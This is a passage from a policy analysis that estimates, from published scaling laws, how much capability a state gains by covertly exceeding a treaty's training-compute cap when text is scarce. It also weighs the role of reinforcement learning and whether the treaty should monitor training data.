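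Reinforcement learning can run out of tasks much sooner than pretraining runs out of text. Generating a token with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and then training on it takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP. With 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens per problem, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP allows 1.6 million problem visits, or 30 passes over a collection the size of Khatri and colleagues'. A covert run of 10^26 FLOP would allow 30,000 passes.

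In their experiments, extra compute meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling is the limit of what that repetition can achieve. They raised it somewhat by dropping any problem the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time, which saves compute but shrinks the pool of useful problems.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to expand the training of agents, models that act through software tools. A developer can add environments (the software a model acts in, such as a code repository with its tests), add tasks, or have the model make more attempts at existing tasks. The researchers varied each over a 32-fold range while holding the others fixed, using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. The table applies their exponents for the 8-billion-parameter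 model to a tenfold increase in each.

| What grows tenfold | Fitted exponent | Cut in the part of the loss that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 22% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject the team tried. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. In a final test at equal compute, a model trained on the mix chosen using the fitted laws succeeded on 51.3 per cent of unseen tasks, against 42.9 per cent for one whose compute went mainly into repeated attempts.

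Under the recommended mix, a developer with a thousand times the compute would use about ten times the environments, six times the tasks, two and a half times the attempts per task and a model six times larger. These figures come from applying the paper's exponents far beyond its largest run, which used less than 10^20 FLOP. If they are even roughly right, the need for tasks grows slowly enough for a large state to meet it.

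A state could also have models write the tasks. A study by He and colleagues put the cost at 15 to 21 cents per synthetic task and about four dollars per synthetic environment. But quality limits how much synthetic data a state can use. The team kept the total amount of data fixed, raised the synthetic share, and noted when success fell 5 per cent below the level with real data only. The ratio of synthetic to real data at that point was about 9 to 1 for environments, 3 to 1 for tasks, and 1.4 to 1 for attempts written by a model. They attribute this order to how closely each kind of data is checked against reality. An environment made of code has to run, whereas nothing outside the model corrects its own attempts.

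To make no more than 30 passes over its problems, the covert run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 53 million of them. Generating that many would cost only about 10 million dollars. But if training can use at most three synthetic tasks for each real one, about 13 million of them would have to be real tasks with answers that a program can check, which is 250 times as many as Khatri and colleagues used.

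The need for an automatic checker limits which subjects reinforcement learning can teach. Programs can compare a mathematical answer with a known one or run tests on computer code, but they can't easily judge a strategy paper or the design of a new experiment. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* noted in 2025 that o1 improved most where answers were verifiable. A faulty checker harms the model, because training reinforces any wrong answer the checker accepts.

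### The base model

In principle, reinforcement learning can work without human data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered board games only by playing against itself. But a language model needs pretraining first, because if it started from random parameters it would almost never produce a correct solution, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining started out better and also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This gain grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The team found the same pattern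 in a billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones, because extra pretraining helped less and less. A state whose pretraining has stalled for lack of text should therefore shift compute towards reinforcement learning, but each unit of that compute will achieve less than it would with a base model trained on more text.

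### Why MIRI limits post-training separately

The draft treaty limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap on training, even for older models trained above that cap. MIRI doesn't explain the factor of ten, but says that researchers understand the gains from post-training and from inference (running a finished model) much less well than those from pretraining.

The evidence on reinforcement learning suggests why a lower limit for post-training makes sense. A developer that post-trains an existing model inherits its pretraining, so it could use its whole allowance to improve V4-Pro, which took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The allowance is also large by the standards of early reasoning models. R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a GPU-hour delivered as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, R1-Zero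 used about 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the limit. That figure is probably too high.

A cheater therefore has a larger surplus in post-training than k suggests. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be legal for pretraining a new model, but it is ten times the limit for reinforcement learning on an old one. The next table assumes that the state spends its whole covert run on reinforcement learning for an old model, and compares it with a developer that uses the full legal allowance on the same model. It converts the difference with Ord's rules of thumb. He estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute per question, and a millionfold increase is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Neither he nor MIRI applies these rules to a treaty.

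| Surplus factor k | Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of the legal limit | Equivalent multiple of reasoning compute | Equivalent multiple of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 300 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |

The last column is less reliable because it builds one rough estimate on another. Both columns assume that the state finds enough new tasks. If it only repeated the old ones, Khatri and colleagues' ceiling suggests that most of the gain at k = 30 and above would disappear. Better algorithms could make the figures too low, as Epoch AI argues.

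The gains do not depend on new pretraining text. The same multiples would apply under a cap of 10^26 FLOP with text exhausted, if the post-training limit were again a tenth of the cap. The state could also split the surplus between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Spending half of it on reinforcement learning would lower the figures in the last column by only a fifth.

### Longer reasoning and more copies

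Ord finds that letting o1 reason for longer, with a hundred times as much compute per question, raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. That is twice the gain from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost the same rate on another AIME test, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80 per cent or rise more slowly.

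Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning depend on each other. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to use reasoning about 30 times longer than its base model could, and the extra length raised its score more than the better reasoning at a fixed length did. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the same was true of recent progress in general. Epoch AI agrees that extra reasoning is often more effective than extra training on tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. But reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

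The gains from running more copies flatten for a different reason. A model may have almost no chance of solving some problems on any one attempt. If it solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Cheng and colleagues tested a base model on BoxNet, a set of planning problems, and 3.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. If every problem had that probability, 1,024 attempts would solve practically all of them. The model solved 34 per cent, so on most of the others its chance of success per attempt must have been well below one in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share solved by about 10 percentage points. Even that gain requires a checker that can pick the right attempt out of a thousand.

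Several copies of a model can also work on a problem together. Meta says this outperforms one agent that thinks for longer, with similar waiting times. Its model scored 58 per cent this way on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

A cap on training runs doesn't limit using a model to answer questions or generate synthetic text, because neither is training. A run at MIRI's cap can produce a model with about 90 billion parameters, and writing a token with it takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A state with 10^26 FLOP of covert compute could use that legal model to write about 500 trillion tokens, or 500 million answers of a million tokens each. To limit this use, a treaty has to control the chips or what they run.

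Companies worry about the cost of longer reasoning because they pay it again with every question. A covert programme with a few important questions would worry much less. The cost of reaching a given score also falls quickly. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. A law-abiding developer can also use longer reasoning and benefits from the same savings, so the cheater's advantage here comes from having more chips.

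### How far this replaces text

The argument that reinforcement learning makes the shortage of text irrelevant is that a checker's verdict on a new solution adds information, which a rewritten page does not, and that compute can produce as many verdicts as there are useful tasks. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. OpenAI's long run of progress on one base model also supports the argument.

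The opposing view is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the model gained in pretraining. In Shen and colleagues' larger models, it raised the success rate of single attempts but hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that share further. Reinforcement learning also reinforced some wrong moves on hard puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that after training on 48,000 mathematics problems, models usually did better on a single attempt but solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model. BoxNet was an exception, with the share solved rising from 34 to 51 per cent.

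They traced part of this to the trained model using a narrower range of methods. Over 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have found those approaches.

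Mathematics training helped on some other subjects and hurt on others. When two base models were trained on the same problems, one often improved on a subject where the other got worse. A checker for mathematics can't supply facts about other subjects, so a state short of factual text in some field can't make up the shortage with any amount of this training.

Compute can best replace training text in mathematics, programming and other work that software can check, which includes much of the engineering in AI research. MIRI considers automated AI research particularly worrying because its spread would make a ban on such research harder to verify. A covert programme trying to automate AI research could accept gains limited to checkable work. Its main difficulty would be that many research results take days of experiments to check, which uses far more compute than marking an exam answer.

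## How much capability a covert surplus buys at different caps

A state that breaks a cap can use its surplus compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. Only pretraining depends heavily on fresh text, so the calculation starts there and adds reinforcement learning afterwards. None of the scaling papers discusses treaties, so every figure below for a cheating state is a new calculation from their published constants.

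### Assumptions

- The cap is 10^24, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and the surplus factor k is 3, 10, 30 or 100.
- The supply of text is either 32 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's V4 corpus, or 80 trillion, the middle of the estimate for all good text on the indexed web. Both sides have the same text, and neither adds synthetic text.
- Each side trains an ordinary model that uses all its parameters for every token, and chooses the model size and number of epochs that give the lowest loss.
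- With fresh text, loss follows the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to C4. These put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter for a run of any size.
- Under the effective-data law, repeated text and extra parameters gradually lose their value, with the constants 15.4 and 5.3.
- Under the penalty law from Lovelace and colleagues, repeated text keeps its value, but each extra epoch adds to the loss in proportion to the number of parameters per unique token. The constant is 0.023.

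### One case step by step

Take a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a surplus of k = 30 and 32 trillion tokens.

1. The covert run has 30 × 10^26 = 3 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. The best model for one pass over 32 trillion tokens has 1.63 trillion parameters, and the pass takes 6 × 1.63 trillion × 32 trillion = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The covert run has 9.6 times as much, so it is data-constrained.
3. The permitted run is not data-constrained. It trains 0.92 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, and its avoidable loss (the part above the floor of 1.87) is 0.06284.
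4. Under the effective-data law, the state does best with 3.6 epochs and 4.3 trillion parameters. The epochs are worth 3.4 passes over fresh text, and the model counts as one with 3.9 trillion parameters. The avoidable loss is 0.03550.
5. With unlimited fresh text, avoidable loss falls as C^−0.176. Reaching 0.03550 would take (0.06284/0.03550)^5.67, or about 25.5 times the cap's compute. This is the fresh-equivalent factor.
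6. Under the penalty law, the split from step 4 would add a penalty of 0.008 and bring the avoidable loss to 0.043. The state does better to train on its text once with 15.6 trillion parameters, which gives 0.0373 and a factor of about 19.

So a thirtyfold surplus is worth 19 to 26 times the cap's compute.

### All the cases

The table gives the fresh-equivalent factor for every combination. "Full" means that the covert run is not data-constrained, so the factor equals k.

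| Cap (FLOP) | k | 32 trillion tokens, effective-data law | 32 trillion, penalty law | 80 trillion tokens, effective-data law | 80 trillion, penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 to 100 | full | full | full | full |
| 10^26 | 3 | full | full | full | full |
| 10^26 | 10 | 9.6 | 8.9 | full | full |
| 10^26 | 30 | 26 | 19 | 30 | 30 |
| 10^26 | 100 | 66 | 37 | 92 | 79 |
| 10^27 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
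| 10^27 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 10^27 | 30 | 13 | 5.7 | 23 | 16 |
| 10^27 | 100 | 22 | 8.0 | 57 | 28 |

With 32 trillion tokens, a permitted run at 10^27 FLOP is already data-constrained, so its effective compute is only 0.89 to 0.96 of its actual compute. The cheater's lead over a compliant rival is therefore slightly larger than the factor in the table. At k = 100, the lead is a factor of 9 to 23, compared with 8 to 22 in the table.

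Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a shortage of general text does not reduce the value of even a hundredfold surplus (k = 100). At 10^26, threefold and tenfold surpluses keep about nine tenths of their value or more. At 10^27, with 32 trillion tokens, a tenfold surplus keeps two thirds of its value under the effective-data law but little more than a third under the penalty law.

Larger surpluses still help in all these cases, but with diminishing returns. At 10^27 with 32 trillion tokens, going from k = 30 to k = 100 multiplies the factor by 1.7 under the effective-data law and by 1.4 under the penalty law, compared with 3.3 for fresh text.

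The penalty-law columns also assume that the state knows to train on its text only once. Suppose it instead increased model size and epochs by the same factor, which is close to the best choice under the effective-data law at small surpluses. At a cap of 10^26 with 32 trillion tokens and k = 100, it would train for between five and six epochs. If the penalty law is right, its hundredfold surplus would then be worth about 1.5 times the cap.

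### What strong regularisation would change

Raising weight decay tenfold cuts the penalty constant from 0.023 to 0.0071. If nothing else changed, the factors in the penalty columns would rise by at most a tenth. At 10^26 with 32 trillion tokens, the factor would be 9.4 instead of 8.9 for k = 10 and 21 instead of 19 for k = 30. It would stay at 37 for k = 100, because the state would still do best with a single pass.

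Strong weight decay also raises the loss floor. In the fits by Lovelace and colleagues, the floor is 1.84 at the usual weight decay of 0.1, 1.91 at 0.5, 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The avoidable loss of a permitted run at 10^26 FLOP is only 0.06, so even the smallest of these increases, 0.07, would be more than the state could gain. The floors come from models with at most a billion parameters and may not hold for larger ones.

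The same paper gives the compute at which each setting overtakes the next weaker one. Dividing that compute by the compute of one optimal pass shows how large a surplus the stronger setting needs.

| Unique tokens | Weight decay of 0.5 pays off above | Weight decay of 1.0 pays off above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 114 times one optimal pass | 360 times |
| 200 million | 74 times | 310 times |
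| 400 million | 55 times | 290 times |

With 32 trillion tokens and a cap of 10^26, a run with k = 100 uses 32 times the compute of one optimal pass. Only the most extreme case in the table, k = 100 at a cap of 10^27, reaches the range where a setting of 1.0 helped, at about 320 times. The thresholds fall as the corpus grows, so they might be lower for a large corpus, but the three sizes tested are too close together to estimate by how much.

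### Why equal drops in loss do not mean equal gains in ability

In the worked example, the covert run lowers the total loss from 1.933 to about 1.906, a drop of 1.4 per cent. Small drops in loss can go with large gains in ability. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.05 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU.

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy to predict or impossible to predict well. An ability may depend on a small share of the tokens, such as the steps of a proof, which hardly affect the average. Errors also compound in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

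How much a benchmark score rises also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models the score as an S-curve in the gap between a model's capability and that difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 on the paper's scale and a model improves by 0.39 units. The score rises from 2 to 8 per cent if the benchmark's difficulty was one unit above the model's capability, but from 32 to 68 per cent if the improvement is centred on the middle of the curve. Very easy and very hard tests therefore show little change even when the loss falls.

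Loss and scores can even move in opposite directions. For each of three budgets of text and compute, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that the Chinchilla law favoured and the one that the effective-data law favoured. In two of the three comparisons, the model with the lower perplexity had the worse average error on 19 language tasks, though by only about 1 per cent. Differences on individual tasks were larger. A model with 2.2 billion parameters and twice the compute of a 700-million-parameter model had 3 per cent lower error on medical exam questions but 9 per cent higher error on the reading test DROP. The models were tiny, and many of the tasks were far too hard for them.

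MIRI suggests two ways to connect loss to ability. One is to ask how hard it would be to tell a model's output from human writing. The other is to show that loss or compute correlates with benchmark scores and that those benchmarks match real uses. Only the second has enough published data for a rough estimate here.

### Capability per tenfold increase in compute

Ho and Denain's team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted a single capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, the team compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation was trained with one recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit), with estimates from 0.12 to 0.20 across the generations. A tenfold increase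 therefore adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different numbers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, reports ECI scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear on the earlier scale, at 1.81 and 1.97, so one unit on that scale equals 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on the version. Tenfold compute then adds 9 or 11 points. Allowing for the spread between the Llama generations widens the range to between 7 and 14.

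A second estimate starts from the speed of frontier progress, which Ho and colleagues put at 0.55 units a year, or 13 to 16 ECI points. If training compute grows about fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability three- to sixfold a year, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year. Progress of 15 points a year then works out to 10 to 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

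This second estimate assumes that all progress comes from training compute and algorithms, and that capability rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase. Some recent progress came from longer reasoning, so the estimate is probably too high. It is also less independent than it looks, because the team's figure of sixfold algorithmic progress already relies on the Llama slope. The uncertainty in that figure runs from no progress to 50-fold a year.

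The Llama slope overstates what a state that already balances model size and training data would gain from more compute. Llama 3's models with 8 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, far more text than was optimal for the smaller model's compute. By the C4 constants, moving from the smaller model to the larger lowered the avoidable loss as much as a 28-fold increase in well-balanced compute would have, although compute rose only ninefold. Some of the measured gain therefore came from correcting the imbalance.

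### The surplus in points

At 10 ECI points per tenfold increase, the fresh-equivalent factors give the following leads over a compliant rival. Each range covers the two laws. Because the rate is uncertain, all the figures could be about 40 per cent too high or 30 per cent too low.

| k | Enough text (cap of 10^24) | Cap of 10^26, 32 trillion tokens | Cap of 10^27, 32 trillion tokens | Most that reinforcement learning could add |
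|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 10 | 10 | about 10 | 6 to 8 | 3 to 4 |
| 30 | 15 | 13 to 14 | 8 to 11 | 4 to 6 |
| 100 | 20 | 16 to 18 | 10 to 14 | 6 to 8 |

The data shortage takes away a much smaller share of the points than of the compute. At 10^27 with k = 100, the state wastes between three quarters and nine tenths of its surplus but still gets half to two thirds of the points it would gain with enough data, because capability grows only with the logarithm of compute.

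For scale, GPT-5 is 25 to 31 points above GPT-4, and the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 5 points of each other. A surplus of k = 3 would be roughly enough to move a developer from tenth place to first. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed amount of compute. At that rate, a tenfold surplus with enough text equals about 16 months of algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold surplus about two and a half years.

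*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that ECI points are hard to interpret as abilities because the index is not tied to anything outside the benchmarks, though this lets it combine many tests. Ho and colleagues partly address the problem by relating their scale to time horizons, the length of the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Their conversion explains 85 per cent of the variation. It implies that tenfold compute makes the horizon about four times longer and hundredfold compute about 17 times longer. At 10^27 with 32 trillion tokens, a hundredfold surplus would make it only four to seven times longer.

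These multiples are rough because the models used for the conversion differ in algorithms and reasoning training as well as compute. A single score also averages out differences between fields. Claude models, for example, do better on coding tests than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one test that uses images. A covert programme focused on one field could get more from its surplus there than the average suggests.

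### Adding reinforcement learning

The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the state spends half its covert compute on reinforcement learning and that a law-abiding developer uses its full post-training allowance, a tenth of the cap. Ord's rule of thumb again converts reinforcement learning compute into its pretraining equivalent. At k = 100, the state would use 500 times the legal allowance on reinforcement learning, which is worth about as much as eight times the pretraining compute, or 9 points.

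Halving the pretraining run loses 3 points when text is plentiful. At 10^27 with 32 trillion tokens and k = 100, it loses only about 1 point, because the second half of the compute adds little. The net gain at k = 100 is therefore 6 points with enough text and about 8 without.

These are upper limits, and the gain could be close to zero if the state ran out of useful tasks. At best, reinforcement learning would make up for much of the capability lost to the text shortage, though mostly in work that software can check.

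### How much the answer moves

The table varies one assumption at a time for a cap of 10^26 with 32 trillion tokens. All rows use the penalty law except the one for the effective-data law.

| Assumption changed | Factor at k = 10 | Factor at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 37 |
| Effective-data law | 9.6 | 66 |
| 80 trillion tokens | 10 | 79 |
| Extra parameters also lose their value, as under the effective-data law | 8 | 15 |
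| Hoffmann and colleagues' constants for fresh text | 8 | 12 |
| Constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to FineWeb | 10 | 100 |

At k = 10, the answer barely changes. At k = 100, it ranges from 12 to 100, mostly depending on the constants used for fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a best ratio of about 140 tokens per parameter for a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, so one optimal pass uses only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The corpus is therefore already too small at the cap, and compute beyond about k = 30 adds nothing. With the FineWeb constants, the exponent for data is much larger than the exponent for model size, so large runs need little text. The same corpus would be enough for runs up to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

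The FineWeb constants fit their own experiments almost perfectly, but the models in those experiments had at most a billion parameters. Extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, the constants imply a model with about two parameters for every token it trains on. Developers of open models use hundreds or thousands of tokens for every active parameter, so these constants are the least plausible of the three.

The penalty law requires a similar extrapolation at large k. With 32 trillion tokens, the best run at a cap of 10^26 and k = 100 has 52 trillion parameters, more than one per token. At 10^27 and k = 100, it has 16 parameters per token. In their main grid, Chai and Xiong did not repeat text in any run with fewer than five training tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues went further and found a limit. On 500 million tokens with ordinary weight decay, their model with 5 billion parameters did worse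 than the one with 2.2 billion, despite using 50 per cent more compute. If large models behave the same way, the factors for the biggest surpluses are too high.

The supply of text could also be smaller than assumed. If only text filtered as strictly as DCLM-baseline (3.6 trillion tokens) is worth using, a cap of 10^24 behaves much like a cap of 10^26 with 32 trillion tokens, and a surplus of k = 100 would be worth 42 to 70 times the cap. If mixture-of-experts models need 670 tokens per active parameter, as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro used, a corpus of 32 trillion tokens would run short at about k = 9 under a cap of 10^24, and k = 100 would be worth 60 to 80 times the cap.

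If rewriting could make all 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web as useful as good text, there would be enough text up to about k = 80 even at a cap of 10^27.

### Setting the cap below or above the data limit

A drafter might take these figures as an argument for a high cap. Where text is already short, a cheater gains less from the same surplus, so cheating is less tempting and a violation upsets the balance between signatories less. At 10^27 with 32 trillion tokens, a tenfold surplus yields 6 to 8 points instead of 10, and a hundredfold surplus yields 10 to 14 instead of 20. MIRI adds that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000.

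The argument fails if the aim is to keep anyone from building a dangerous system, because a high cap allows everyone to build more capable models openly. Under a cap of 10^24, a cheater with k = 100 gains 20 points over the permitted run. Under a cap of 10^27, every law-abiding developer would be about 30 points above that same 10^24 run, and a cheater with k = 10 would be 36 to 38 points above it. Raising the cap a thousandfold therefore adds about 30 points for everyone, while the text shortage narrows the cheater's lead by only a few.

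MIRI describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality that exist when the agreement starts. Inspectors would therefore check monitored runs against a whitelist of permitted algorithms and flag anything newer. A covert run would escape this check, so a cheater could combine its surplus compute with newer methods. The factors above leave out that advantage, which would matter at every cap.

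For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, negotiators should assume that a covert surplus keeps its full value for general text. To leave a safety margin for a covert run at 100 times the cap (k = 100), they would have to be comfortable with someone training at 10^26 FLOP, or else set a lower cap. They should not count on the data limit to protect them, because for a corpus of 32 trillion tokens it lies somewhere between 4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and better use of text would raise it.

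### Whether to monitor data as well

The case for monitoring data is strongest under high caps, where compute is plentiful and text becomes the scarce input. If a cheater secretly had 80 trillion good tokens instead of 32 trillion, the extra text would add 4 or 5 points at k = 100 under a cap of 10^27 FLOP and 1 to 3 points under a cap of 10^26. Counting only chips would not detect this extra text. A few platforms hold the largest private stores of text and could in principle report large transfers. Specialist text is scarce even near 10^24 FLOP, and a state might want it for a purpose such as weapons design.

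Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, more general text would not make a covert surplus more useful, because the state already has enough. Text is also much harder to control than chips, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Open collections with trillions of tokens are already on servers in many countries, and no treaty could remove every copy. Inspectors looking for hidden text would have to search private messages and official records, which few governments would allow. A state could also use its surplus compute to make synthetic text or train models on reinforcement-learning tasks, neither of which needs a large new supply of human writing.

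Under a low cap, general monitoring of text would therefore cost a great deal and achieve almost nothing, so narrower rules make more sense. The draft treaty already lets inspectors review the data of declared runs. Signatories could extend that review to bulk transfers of specialist collections and large sets of reinforcement-learning tasks with checkers, which are smaller, newer and less widely copied than web text. They could also count the compute used to generate training text towards the limits, so that law-abiding developers could not get around the cap by generating text with uncounted compute. Under a cap of 10^26 or higher, reporting of very large text transfers between companies and governments would also be worth considering, though it would not cover a state's own records.
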